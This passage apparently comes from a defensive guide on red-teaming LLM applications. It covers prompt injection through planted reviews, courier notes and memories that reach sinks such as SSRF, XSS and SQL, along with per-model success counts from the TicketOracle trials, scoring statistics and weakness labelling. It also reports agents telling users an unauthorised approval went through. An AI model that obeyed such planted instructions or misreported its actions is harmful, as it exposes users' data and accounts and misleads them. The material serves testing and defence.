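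The case fails at step 2 if the shop saves the preference, even if the model later ignores it, because the server has accepted a request that the customer didn't intend. The next day's result shows how much harm the flaw could do. The harmless preference tests this only partly, since a model might use it readily but be more careful with a payment address. The team could repeat the case with an invented payment address, because no money can move on the copy.

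OWASP now gives such delayed effects more attention. Its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists a newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual with eight phases. One phase tests whether a compromise can outlast a chat session by corrupting an agent's memory or tools, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual. The manual was open for public comment when NeuralTrust described it in July.

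Deleting the memory should end the attack, but the testers should also check that it does. The AI Exchange recommends confirming that deleting a document also removes its search index entry and any temporary copies. The same check makes sense for memories, so the test customer should ask for one more recommendation after deleting the preference.

### Testing the sink without the model

Suppose in case 6 the model reads the courier note and refuses to change the address. As with the chat page and the database, the refusal doesn't show whether the sink is safe, because the code that changes addresses might still accept the tool call if the model made it.

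The AI Exchange recommends sending test tool calls directly to the component that checks permissions, without involving the model. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions doesn't count as an enforced control. A document search that returns another customer's file to the model has already failed.

With both kinds of test, the team can interpret the results as follows:

| | The sink rejects the test call | The sink accepts the test call |
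|---|---|---|
| **The model refuses** | Both barriers held in this test | The refusal hides a flaw in the application |
| **The model complies** | The application stopped the attack | The attack works |

The testers should insert the test call where the application receives the model's output, so that all the application's later checks run as usual. If the testers sent a query straight to the database, they would skip those checks and might report a flaw that an attacker couldn't reach.

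The test through the model is still necessary because it shows whether an outsider's text can produce the harmful call, which affects how urgent the repair is. The developers should fix both kinds of flaw, but they should start with one that any reviewer can exploit today before one that the current model has refused to trigger in every test.

### Running the cases and keeping records

The testers run one case at a time and remove the planted text before starting the next. Otherwise, the assistant might read the review from case 3 while they are testing case 5, and they wouldn't know which text caused the result. They also repeat each case because the model's replies vary.

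The AI Exchange advises testing single messages and longer conversations separately. A model that resists an instruction in the first message may follow it after ten turns of gradual persuasion. The AI Exchange also recommends sending the attacks through the application's normal interface, so that the test includes its filters.

For each attempt, the team saves:

- the time, the test account and the model version;
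- the full prompt, including any documents or memories that the application added;
- the model's raw reply and its tool calls;
- what happened at the sink, such as the rows that a query returned;
- any requests that the application or browser sent to outside servers.

The last item matters because an assistant can send data to an attacker through a tool and still give the user an ordinary answer. A tester who reads only the answer would record the attack as a failure.

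OWASP recommends recording prompts at every stage of processing, in logs that nobody can alter. The testers should also note whether the shop's monitoring detected the attack. The team should restrict access to these records because they contain working attack text.

### What automated tools test

Automated tools can send far more prompts than a person could. One widely used open-source tool is promptfoo. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was acquiring the tool's developer. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming* describes how the tool generates hostile inputs, sends them to an application and judges the responses using fixed rules or another model. A run can cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

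The documentation separates threats to the model from threats that arise only when developers connect it to an application, such as indirect prompt injection, SQL injection through a tool and data leaks through Markdown images. It recommends testing the whole application, including its tools and filters, in an environment close to production.

For most teams, Promptfoo recommends black-box testing, in which the tester sees only what goes into the application and what comes out. This view is realistic for an outside attacker, but it isn't enough to score most of the bookshop cases. If the assistant replies that it has changed an address, the reply doesn't show whether the address changed. Nor does a reply show whether a browser ran the markup in it, or whether a support agent's browser would run it later. To find out, the team has to connect Promptfoo to the application's logs or check the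 sinks separately.

NVIDIA's garak, another open-source tool, sends sets of attack prompts to a model and uses detectors to look for signs of success in the replies. Some of its tests check whether the model will produce markup or SQL that could be dangerous in another component. These tests provide useful evidence about the first half of a hybrid attack, but garak's detectors don't check whether the page encodes the markup.

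OWASP also warns against reading too much into automated scores. An application that passes most of a tool's tests may still fail others, and a poor score may partly reflect tests designed for a different model, so people need to check the results for false alarms and missed attacks. Automated tools seem best suited to trying many variations of a prompt after testers have worked out by hand where the output goes and how to recognise a successful attack.

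### Clean-up and retest

After the tests, the team deletes the planted reviews, courier notes, memories and saved conversations, and any copies in search indexes. It also cancels the test logins and stops any agents or scheduled tasks that the attacks created, because these could keep running, as the AgentForger agent did. Searching the whole system for the markers helps find anything left over.

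The developers then fix the flaws, and the testers rerun the failed cases. They should repeat both the attack through the model and the direct test of the sink, and check every page that displays the result. For the banking assistant, a fuller retest would also have included opening a reply on the support staff's screen.

The retest should also include ordinary requests. If the bookshop stops XSS by removing all formatting from replies, its price tables may become unreadable. If the shop changes its model, the testers should repeat every case that goes through the model, because the new one may comply where the old one refused. They need to repeat the direct tests of the sinks only when the shop changes its code, settings or permissions.

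## Scoring a drill: the TicketOracle trials

Teams usually summarise a drill by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that met a stated definition of success. The rate depends heavily on that definition and on how the testers repeated the attempts. TicketOracle, a concert information site that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built as a test application, is a useful example because they published the count for nearly every combination of model and attack. They ran the trials in April 2026 and published the results in August.

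### Why the trials use server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to contact an address that the attacker normally can't reach. Many companies have administration pages that accept connections only from the same machine or network. Some of these pages don't require a password, because the developers assumed that no outsider could open them. An outsider who can choose which address the server fetches can reach these pages through the server. Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) has a similar name but works through the victim's browser.

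Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian chose SSRF from their eight attack classes because it is a clear case of a confused deputy. This section uses SSRF to represent the three main flaws because comparable counts are scarce. SQL injection has also been measured in trials, but the evidence on XSS through model output consists of individual cases. The two researchers plan to extend TicketOracle to XSS and SQL injection.

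The SSRF results are informative about the first half of a hybrid attack, in which text leads a model to make a call it shouldn't. They are much less informative about the second half, because the SSRF attack doesn't run a script in another person's browser or forge a browser request.

Some other trials from 2026 come closer to XSS and CSRF. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents in browsers carry private data from one site to another. All five browsers sometimes did, even without an attack. The result resembles XSS, but the agent copies the data itself and no script runs inside the trusted page.

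*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, October 2026) reports the closest trial to CSRF. A note on a web page led browser agents to approve a stranger's access to the user's account, or to send the account's billing events to an outside address. Without a defence, the attack worked in all 73 attempts. It wasn't strictly CSRF, because the agent opened and submitted the site's genuine form. No published trial seems to have measured strict CSRF against an assistant, or XSS through model output.

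### An application without protection

TicketOracle stores concerts, prices and reviews. Its assistant has one tool, which takes a web address, sends a request to it from the server and returns the response. An administration interface on the same machine accepts only local connections. It exposes user records and can create or delete users and events.

The application deliberately does not check the addresses the model supplies, so the attack works once the model makes the call. The trials therefore mainly measure the models. They can't show how often SSRF would succeed against a properly built application.

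In four of the five scenarios, the attacker types to the assistant directly:

- **Port probing:** the attacker learns whether a service is listening on a particular port of the server.
- **Data leak:** the assistant fetches user records from the administration interface.
- **State change:** the assistant opens an address that, for example, deletes a user.
- **Blind change:** the assistant makes the same kind of change, but the server returns an empty response.

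In the fifth scenario, the attacker hides instructions in a concert review, and the assistant reads them when another user asks about that concert.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models with ten attempts per scenario. They also made a "hardened" version of the application. Its system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others, but the code would still fetch any address.

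The table gives the number of successes out of ten. All four direct attacks scored zero against every model in the hardened version, so the direct columns cover only the unhardened version.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind change | Indirect, unhardened | Indirect, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
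| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direct attacks on the unhardened version succeeded in 143 of 280 attempts, or about 51%. Two models never failed the test and one failed every time, so a team needs the figure for the model it uses rather than this average.

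Testing only one scenario would also have been misleading. GPT-oss triggered the state change every time but never leaked data when the attacker asked directly. Almost every direct attack succeeded against Qwen and DeepSeek, but none of the indirect ones did.

### Did hardening make Llama worse?

The hardened prompt stopped every direct attack. Its list of permitted addresses was part of the prompt, so the model itself had to apply it, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list catches a bad address before the model's reasoning can act on it.

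With the indirect attack, Llama's failures rose from 6 to 10 out of 10, GPT-oss's fell from 5 to 0, and the other five models stayed at 0. The paper gives the unhardened indirect figures only in the text, so its results table alone shows neither change.

The researchers conclude that hardening amplified the attack on Llama, but the review in the hardened test also contained extra text meant to get around the list of permitted addresses. Llama may have done worse because of the longer system prompt, the new review, or both. A fairer comparison would have tried both reviews on both versions.

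The samples are also small. Llama had 16 successes and 4 failures across the two versions, with ten attempts at each. If the version made no difference, all four failures would still fall under the same version about 9% of the time. The equivalent figure for GPT-oss is about 3%, so its improvement is better supported than Llama's decline. Both calculations assume that the attempts were independent, but they were not.

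Llama had a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse others, yet it fetched a forbidden address all 10 times. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build the address itself from a valid event number, and that network rules stop the server from reaching internal addresses. They didn't test either measure.

Before testing a check outside the model, Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. It succeeded in only 1 of 10 on another version of the pages, which marked the planted note as untrusted and used more familiar login terms. A team that tested only on that version would have thought the instruction was a strong defence.

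He then had the server check each request against what the user's task had named. The agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attempts, and the server rejected every one. It allowed all 73 requests the user had authorised. In this test the server received a correct list of authorised actions, which would be harder to produce from ordinary users' instructions.

### What zero out of ten means

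GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no successes in any cell of the table. If an attack has a true success rate of p and every attempt is independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. For a true rate of 10%, this is about 35%, so a ten-attempt drill would often miss such an attack.

The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

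(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.741

p ≈ 0.259

Zero successes in ten independent attempts are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. By the same reasoning, ten successes out of ten suggest a true rate of at least 74%. Hossen reports a lower limit of 69.2% for the same score because he uses a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end.

More attempts narrow the range fairly slowly. A team needs 59 independent failures in a row to bring the one-sided bound below 5%. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of defences against indirect injection, uses a slightly different formula and gives an upper bound of 8.8% for zero successes in 40 runs.

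The ten attempts in each TicketOracle cell shared one conversation, and the application sent the earlier messages to the model each time. Earlier refusals in that history may have made the model more likely to refuse again. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian noticed something like this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose refusals of port-probing requests shrank from long explanations to almost single words.

At the extreme, the first reply could determine the other nine. The ten attempts would then contain only as much information as one, and the upper bound after a single failure is 95%. The replies are probably only partly dependent. Of the 42 cells in the table, 35 are either 0 or 10. One would expect this pattern if earlier replies influenced later ones, but also if the models were consistent, and the published counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

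Testers can avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for each attempt and restoring the application's data. To test gradual persuasion, they should count the whole conversation as one attempt.

Even independent repeats of the same text measure only how well that text works. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a November study of injection through documents, one type of attack had a 0% success rate against Claude Sonnet 5, but the average across all types was 10.7%. NIST, the US standards agency, says tests of agent hijacking need to adapt as systems become resistant to known attacks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian didn't try to improve their prompts against the models that refused, so a determined attacker might do better.

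### Successes that a score can miss

In every scenario except the blind change, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant made the call and repeated the result in its reply. This rule suits a data leak to an outsider, who needs to see the data, but it works less well for a state change. If the assistant deleted a user and then answered normally about concert tickets, the attempt would count as a failure even though the deletion had worked.

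Gemini's score of 7 on the data leak is ambiguous in the same way. In the other three attempts, the model may have refused, or it may have fetched the records and left them out of its reply. For the blind change, the researchers checked an audit log to see whether the request had arrived. The same log could probably have shown what happened in the other cases too.

Under TicketOracle's usual rule, a perfectly hidden attack would count as a failure. A contest run by the security company Gray Swan used nearly the opposite rule, requiring attackers to hijack an agent without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded against every model in the contest.

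A definition of success can also make an attack look more effective than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examined a benchmark that counted an attack as successful when an agent used the attacker's tool. The benchmark always included that tool in the small set available for each task. When the agent could choose from the full set, the success rate fell from 70% to 9.25%.

### A score for each stage

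One way to avoid these problems is to record how far each attempt got along the path from text to effect. For TicketOracle, this would give four stages:

| Stage | Evidence | Example from the data leak |
|---|---|---|
| Model complied | The model's raw output | The model agrees to fetch the user records |
| Tool call issued | The application's log of tool calls | The call contains the internal address |
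| Sink acted | The log of the component that received the call | The administration interface returns the records |
| Harm possible | Who could see or suffer the effect | An outsider can read the records in the reply |

XSS needs no tool call, so the second stage is a reply that contains the markup. The last two stages cover whether the markup ran and in whose browser.

The team reports the number of attempts that reached each stage, out of the same total. Suppose the bookshop's testers try the courier note attack 20 times. The model starts to follow the note 12 times but issues a valid call only 9 times, and the shop changes the address all 9 times. The score is 12, 9, 9 and 9 out of 20. If the developers then require confirmation on a separate page, a retest might give 12, 9, 0 and 0, because the application now stops the attack even though the model is as easy to mislead as before.

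In one of Hossen's tests, the user authorised access to one account and the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong request in all 5 attempts, while GPT-5.5 submitted it in none of 8. The server rejected Haiku's requests, so no approval went through with either model, and the final rate alone would not show the difference between them. If a developer removed the server's check, only GPT-5.5 would still have some protection.

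Attacks can also fail because the agent isn't good enough at carrying them out. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, separately measures how often agents start following an attacker's instructions and how often they complete the attacker's goal. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), simple injections diverted agents in up to 86% of cases, but attackers reached their goal in at most 17%. WASP's developers call this "security by incompetence".

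Newer tests still show a gap between diverting an agent and completing the attack. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (November 2026) reports that attacks diverted ordinary web agents in up to 52.8% of cases and reached their goal in at most 5.6%. A more capable agent might complete more of the attacks it starts, so developers can't rely on the lower figure staying low.

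A forged memory reaches the sink before it reaches the model, so *MemSecBench* (2026) has separate stages for writing a memory, acting on it and forgetting it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured some of the later steps. In tests where agents took actions, the system retrieved a planted memory 94% to 98% of the time when the user's request was closely related to it, but 13% to 18% of the time otherwise. Once retrieved for a related request, the memory affected the agent's behaviour in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. The bookshop's two-day test could easily miss a planted memory if the tester asked about books unrelated to it.

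Testers should use logs as the evidence for each stage, because the agent's account may be wrong. In 2 of the 53 attempts in which Hossen's server rejected an approval, the agent told the user that access had been approved. In another 49, it recommended that the user approve the request. A user who followed that advice would have completed the attack.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) also relies on logs. In its tests of credential theft, a script checks whether the stolen data reached the attacker's server. An attempt counts as a full compromise if both the username and password arrived, and as a partial leak if only one did.

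### How severe is a success?

Success rate measures how often an attack works, and severity measures how much damage it can do. DeepSeek R1 scored 10 on port probing and 7 on the blind change. Port probing reveals whether a service is listening, which may help an attacker plan another attack. The blind change is more severe, even though it succeeded less often, because it can delete a user's account.

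A low attack success rate may also give little protection. An attack that works one time in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. An attacker can often retry a direct attack, and a planted review can take effect any time someone asks about that concert.

Security teams often rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores exploitability, or how easily an attacker can use a flaw, separately from impact. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) adapts CVSS to LLM applications, using a healthcare assistant as an example. The paper first lists an attack's preconditions, such as access to the channel that carries the prompt, and then the attack steps. It calculates exploitability across this whole path and assigns the impact to the attacker's final goal, such as leaking health records.

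This approach works well for hybrid attacks because a prompt injection has no fixed severity. In TicketOracle, the same planted review could lead to a port probe or a deleted account. CVSS has no field for a measured success rate, so a drill's report should give the rate next to the severity score. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) similarly reports how often each coding model wrote vulnerable code and, separately, what share of that code had high or critical flaws.

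Testers also have to judge severity by more than the effect they produced, because they chose a harmless one. In the bookshop's SQL writing test, a successful attack changes one value in a dummy table, but its severity depends on which real tables the same database account could change.

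## Turning failed cases into shared rules

A drill's scores and severity ratings describe one application at one time. To help other teams, or the same team a year later, somebody has to turn the failed cases into reusable rules. A shared rulebook is a maintained set of tests, detection rules, design rules and weakness labels that more than one team uses. The term is not standard, and the rulebook is not a single document. Teams keep its contents in public catalogues, advisories and their own test code.

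### One failed case, from record to rule

Suppose the bookshop's testers post a book review containing instructions for the assistant, and a second test customer asks about the book. The assistant's reply contains markup, and a harmless marker script runs in the second customer's browser. The team could handle this invented case as follows:

1. The testers record the review, the full prompt, the model's raw reply, the model version and the account in which the script ran.
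2. They reproduce the attack in new conversations. The model writes the markup in 6 of 20 attempts, and the page runs it all 6 times. An ordinary review never has this effect.
3. They look for the component at fault. When they replace the model's reply with a fixed one that contains the marker, the page runs that too.
4. They label the weakness as cross-site scripting, reached through prompt injection.
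5. The developers change the page so that it sanitises every reply.
6. They add a regression test, which is a test that runs again after every change. It sends the fixed reply to the page and fails if the marker runs.
7. They share a redacted account that gives the entry point, the component, the effect and the fix, but not the text of the review.

Step 3 matters most. If the testers had stopped after step 2, they might have correctly concluded that the assistant follows instructions in reviews, and then blocked this review's wording. The page would still have run markup that reached the model through an uploaded file.

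The report should include the rate from step 2 because a single pass or fail is misleading when a model's replies vary, as OWASP points out in its AI Exchange. The team should also keep the original review as a second, private test and rerun it whenever the model changes, as MITRE advises in its catalogue entry for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

### Choosing the label

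A label lets other teams search for the same flaw and its known fixes. OWASP's lists name broad risks, while MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives a number to each type of underlying mistake. Singh and colleagues map the 2025 OWASP list to CWE entries. These are the rows most relevant to hybrid attacks:

| OWASP risk (2025) | CWE entries in the mapping |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79 (XSS), 89 (SQL injection), 94 (code injection), 77 (command injection), 1427 (prompt injection) |
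| Improper output handling | 116 (improper encoding of output), 502 (unsafe loading of stored objects) |
| Excessive agency | 862 (missing authorisation), 306 (missing authentication) |

The mapping is a useful starting point, but it puts XSS and SQL injection under prompt injection. This grouping fits the survey's view that all three attacks exploit systems that mistake data for instructions. It is less helpful for repair, because the bookshop's developers fixed how the page handles output. A team that looked up only "improper output handling" would find the entry on encoding but not the one on XSS.

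CSRF (CWE-352) is missing from both the mapping and MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of 17 entries published in April 2026. The selection includes XSS and server-side request forgery but not SQL injection. Testers should therefore search the full catalogue of 944 weaknesses. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from mistakes found in most kinds of software.

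A hybrid attack usually needs at least two labels, a combination MITRE calls a chain. In one of its examples, prompt injection (CWE-1427) in a framework lets an attacker make the service fetch any web address (CWE-918). The second label matters because fixing one weakness can leave the other in place. In another MITRE example, a program asks a chatbot to compare two weaknesses and encodes the answer before displaying it, so the answer can't cause XSS. A user can still add an instruction and get a poem in the style of a pirate, because encoding the answer doesn't prevent prompt injection.

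The right label for the first half of the bookshop case is less clear. MITRE warns that CWE-1427 may not fit an indirect injection if the real mistake was building a prompt from a source the application should not have trusted. An advisory for Eclipse Theia, a tool for building programming environments, deals with this by using both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which covers functionality included from an untrusted source.

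OWASP's labels also need a year because the order changed in the 2026 list. A record labeled only "LLM05", the 2025 number for improper output handling, could lead a later reader to the wrong risk.

### Four kinds of rule

The same failed case can produce several rules, and they differ in how well they cope when an attacker rewrites the review.

| Kind of rule | Example for the bookshop | If the attacker rewords the review |
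|---|---|---|
| Detection pattern | Flag reviews that contain phrases from the attack | It often misses the new version |
| Guardrail policy | Have a second model check reviews for instructions to the assistant | It may still work, but the attacker can try to mislead the second model |
| Design requirement | Sanitise every model reply before a page displays it | It still works, because the page never considers the review |
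| Regression test | Replay the old review, or send a fixed reply to the page | The replay says little about the new version, but the page test is still valid |

Some detection patterns match the model's output instead of its input. A rule that flags any reply containing a script element works regardless of how the attacker phrased the review, but it still depends on the form of the markup. The banking assistant's filter failed because it blocked a familiar form and missed a less familiar one.

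A regression test alerts developers when somebody has removed or weakened a protection, perhaps by adding a page that displays replies without the sanitiser, but it doesn't block anything itself. The alert is valuable because the same saved reply may appear on several pages that different people maintain.

Design requirements are the easiest rules to share, since they need no attack text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* lists several, such as encoding output for the place where it will appear and giving tools as few privileges as possible. But general requirements can be too strict for some applications. The guidance's instruction not to run model-written SQL directly would, if taken literally, rule out most text-to-SQL applications, including those with a read-only account and limits on which rows each user can see. A shared rule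 should therefore include its reason, so that teams unable to follow it know what their substitute has to achieve.

### Guardrail policies and validators

Guardrails are checks that developers place on the text going into or coming out of a model. McHugh and colleagues describe a scheme from Preamble with three kinds of rule. The first is a classifier that an organisation trains on its own data to recognise breaches of its policies. The second uses language-processing rules to find personal information. The third is a plain-language rule that a language model applies to each text.

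An organisation can combine these rules into a policy and attach it to a particular assistant, along with a choice of model and a way to resolve conflicts between rules. The bookshop's public and support-desk assistants could share a rule against following instructions in reviews, but only the public one would have a rule against displaying home addresses, since support staff need to see them.

The arrangement is sensible because it lets a team write a rule once and reuse it. But Preamble designed the framework to fit AI systems to different users' values, not to stop web attacks, and the paper reports no results for it against hybrid attacks. Some of the three kinds of rule would also be easier to share than others. A second company could quickly copy the plain-language rule, although its model might interpret the rule differently, but it would have trouble obtaining a classifier trained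 on the first company's private data.

Guardrails AI offers a library of validators, which are ready-made checks on a model's input or output. In their August 2026 paper, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that these validators, including those for prompt injection in general, did not directly apply to most of their eight classes of web attack. The exception was a SQL validator, which can help block harmful generated queries.

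The paper devotes only a paragraph to this and doesn't report how many validators it examined or test any of them, so this isn't a measurement of the product. SQL would be an understandable exception, because a program can parse a query and check it against a list of forbidden parts, however the user phrased the question. The validator still can't replace database permissions, because a harmful query may contain nothing obviously forbidden.

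HTML also has a grammar that a program can parse, and sanitisers already do this to prevent XSS. A validator for CSRF would make less sense because the forged request reaches the server without passing through the model, so a check on the model's text would miss it.

### Blocklists and fixed attack sets

A serious objection to building rules from failed cases is that attackers don't have to repeat them. David C of the NCSC warns against "deny-listing", or blocking content that matches known attacks, because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction to a model. He also advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. The best-known attack phrases also no longer worked reliably on the newer models that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried, so a filter for those phrases may mostly block attacks that would have failed anyway.

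The same objection applies to tests. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a November study of automated prompt-injection testing, quotes a warning that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The quotation comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The sentence had already appeared word for word in Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in a section on attackers who adapt to their target.

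The earlier card also shows how much persistence can matter. An automated attacker tried to inject instructions into coding tasks and refined its attacks as it went. Against Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, it succeeded in 0.7% of cases with one attempt and in 17.5% with 200. Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) in support of its warning. According to Damianakis and Psounis, that study tested twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Once the attackers adapted, most of the defences let through more than 90% of attacks.

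Damianakis and Psounis found something similar when they moved a fixed attack text from one benchmark to another. Against an open model, the unchanged text worked in none of 41 scenarios. When their program reworked the text, with up to 529 attempts per scenario, it worked in 12. Some of that difference comes from the extra attempts, but a team that had only replayed the old text would have reported no successful attacks.

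Training a model on failed cases can cause a similar problem. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on attacks that clustered around two templates. An unfamiliar kind of attack then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

OWASP's AI Exchange recommends adding automatic variations to each test, such as synonyms and format changes, and regularly reviewing which attacks to include. It warns that resisting simple variations mainly protects a system from casual attackers, and that a system that could cause severe harm has to withstand attackers who make an effort.

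### Rules that don't depend on wording

The objection applies only to rules about the attacker's text, and a rulebook can contain other rules. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider checks in the application's own code the most important protection because they don't depend on the model complying. If the bookshop's database account is read-only, an attacker can't gain write access by rewording a review. Damianakis and Psounis make a similar point about designs such as CaMeL, which keep outside text from controlling an agent's actions. These designs resist injected text by construction, so rewriting the text can't test them.

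They need a different kind of regression test. The team can send a forbidden tool call straight to the permission check, or a fixed reply to the page, as in step 6. Such a test will still work when attackers find new phrases, but it will need updating when the developers add a new tool or page.

MITRE's entry on prompt injection rates cleaning user input to remove anything misleading or dangerous as highly effective, which seems at first to contradict the NCSC. In its chatbot example, though, the input should be a weakness number, and the code rejects any other format. This works well for an order number at the bookshop, but a book review can contain almost any sentence, so there is no comparable format to enforce.

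Rules at the sink don't stop text that merely misleads a reader, and stricter designs can make an agent less useful. Damianakis and Psounis replayed previously successful attacks against three defences that control what an agent may do. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again, but the agents' performance on ordinary tasks fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. They did not adapt the attacks to the defences, so the true success rates could be higher.

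In September, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, to extend its guidance towards enforcing rules while an agent runs. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian likewise suggest tools that monitor an agent's actions before they take effect, but did not test one.

### Do web application firewalls fail?

Web application firewalls often compare a site's traffic with patterns from known attacks. McHugh and colleagues claim in their abstract that these firewalls fail, but they didn't test this, and the body of their paper is more cautious. There they write that firewalls struggle with generated attacks that don't match known patterns, and are "no longer sufficient on their own". They still include firewalls in their recommended defences, for compatibility with older systems.

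The cautious version is plausible because a firewall that checks requests for scripts will miss any that the model writes later. A firewall can also inspect replies, but patterns are harder to match if the chat service sends each reply in small pieces. When an instruction leads the assistant to misuse a permitted tool, there may be no web attack pattern to find.

Firewalls still have some use for an LLM application because attackers can reach its login forms, search boxes and APIs in the usual ways. The SQL injection in McKinsey's Lilli went through an ordinary entry point, where a firewall might at least have made the attack harder. No public evidence shows whether one would have stopped it.

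A fair test would run the same hybrid attacks with the firewall on and off, and count how many reached each stage. It would also include conventional attacks on the same site. Until someone publishes such a test, the evidence supports treating a firewall as an extra layer that can't replace checks at the sink. It does not show that firewalls fail in general.

### The cost of false alarms

A detection rule can work well in a drill and still be impractical in use, because attacks are rare among real messages. Suppose the bookshop's assistant receives a million messages in a month, and 100 of them are attacks. A detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages:

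Attacks flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

Ordinary messages flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of alerts that are attacks: 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Only about one alert in 112 is an attack, and the detector misses ten attacks. If staff need two minutes to check each alert, the month's alerts take about 336 hours. If the shop blocks flagged messages automatically, it refuses nearly 10,000 ordinary ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half the alerts to be real attacks.

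Applying the rule closer to the sink can help. Suppose only 5,000 of the messages, including 50 of the attacks, lead the model to request a change of address. A detector with the same error rates would flag 45 attacks and about 50 ordinary requests, so nearly half its alerts would be real. It would not cover the other 50 attacks, which have other aims and need their own rules.

Failed tool calls are another fairly rare signal. David C recommends logging and responding to them, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. The number of alerts also affects how a team judges its drill. OWASP's AI Exchange allows a team to accept a successful attack if the system raises an alert and staff can respond quickly enough. It is hard to argue that staff can do so when the alert arrives among 10,000 others.

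### Where to publish a rule

Each public channel accepts a different kind of contribution, and none takes the whole case.

| Channel | What it accepts | What the bookshop could offer |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP lists | Expert judgement and evidence about broad risks | The case as one more incident |
| MITRE's CWE | Types of weakness, with examples | Usually nothing new, as XSS already has an entry |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems, and case studies | An account of the attack's steps |
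| Vulnerability advisories | A flaw in a particular product, with affected versions and a fix | A report to the supplier, if the chat page is a bought component |
| Open detection-rule collections | Patterns to search for in logs or traffic | A rule that flags replies containing scripts |

OWASP's 2026 list refers readers to related entries in ATLAS, which describes what attackers do, and CWE, which describes developers' mistakes. OWASP does not rank individual findings. *Prompt Injection*, a cross-reference page on a personal website, lists prompt injection as ATLAS technique AML.T0051 alongside several CWE entries.

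Advisories are the most specific channel for sharing failed cases. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public listing of advisories by weakness, includes one from November 2026 for Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted programming assistant. Crafted content that the agent repeated back to a user could let an outsider run commands in that user's workspace. Amazon labelled the flaw both command injection and prompt injection, and named the models it occurred with. Amazon had already fixed the service, so customers didn't need to do anything.

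Detection-rule collections use standard formats, such as Sigma, an open format for searching logs. A Sigma rule can include a note on likely false alarms. The note is worth including because a pattern that rarely appears in one shop's replies may be common on a site that teaches web programming.

Complete public records of a red-team finding becoming a rule for other organisations are hard to find. The nearest case is MITRE's label for prompt injection, which Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted in June 2024. A working group on AI gave feedback, and MITRE published the entry that November. Advisories now use it as a shared label, but MITRE doesn't record whether it came from a particular red-team exercise.

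A second case involved red-teaming but no shared rule. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers used prompt injection to find weaknesses in early versions of its classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its own safeguards.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, lists no related defensive techniques on its page for CWE-1427, though the page is experimental and may change. For now, a developer who starts from the CWE label has to look for defences elsewhere, including in the CWE entry's own advice.

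### What to withhold

The redacted account should let another team look for the same mistake without giving an attacker a working exploit. CIRCL lists a GitLab advisory from February 2025 that does this well. It states that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, and gives the affected and fixed versions. The public entry links to GitLab's internal discussion and the technical report with the exploit, but both require permission to read.

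The Eclipse Theia advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* goes a little further. It explains that when a user opened a malicious code repository, the repository could replace the assistant's instructions, which could lead to leaked data or unauthorised commands. It also credits the finder. The advisory's description contains no attack text, but a developer of a similar tool could still check for the same sequence.

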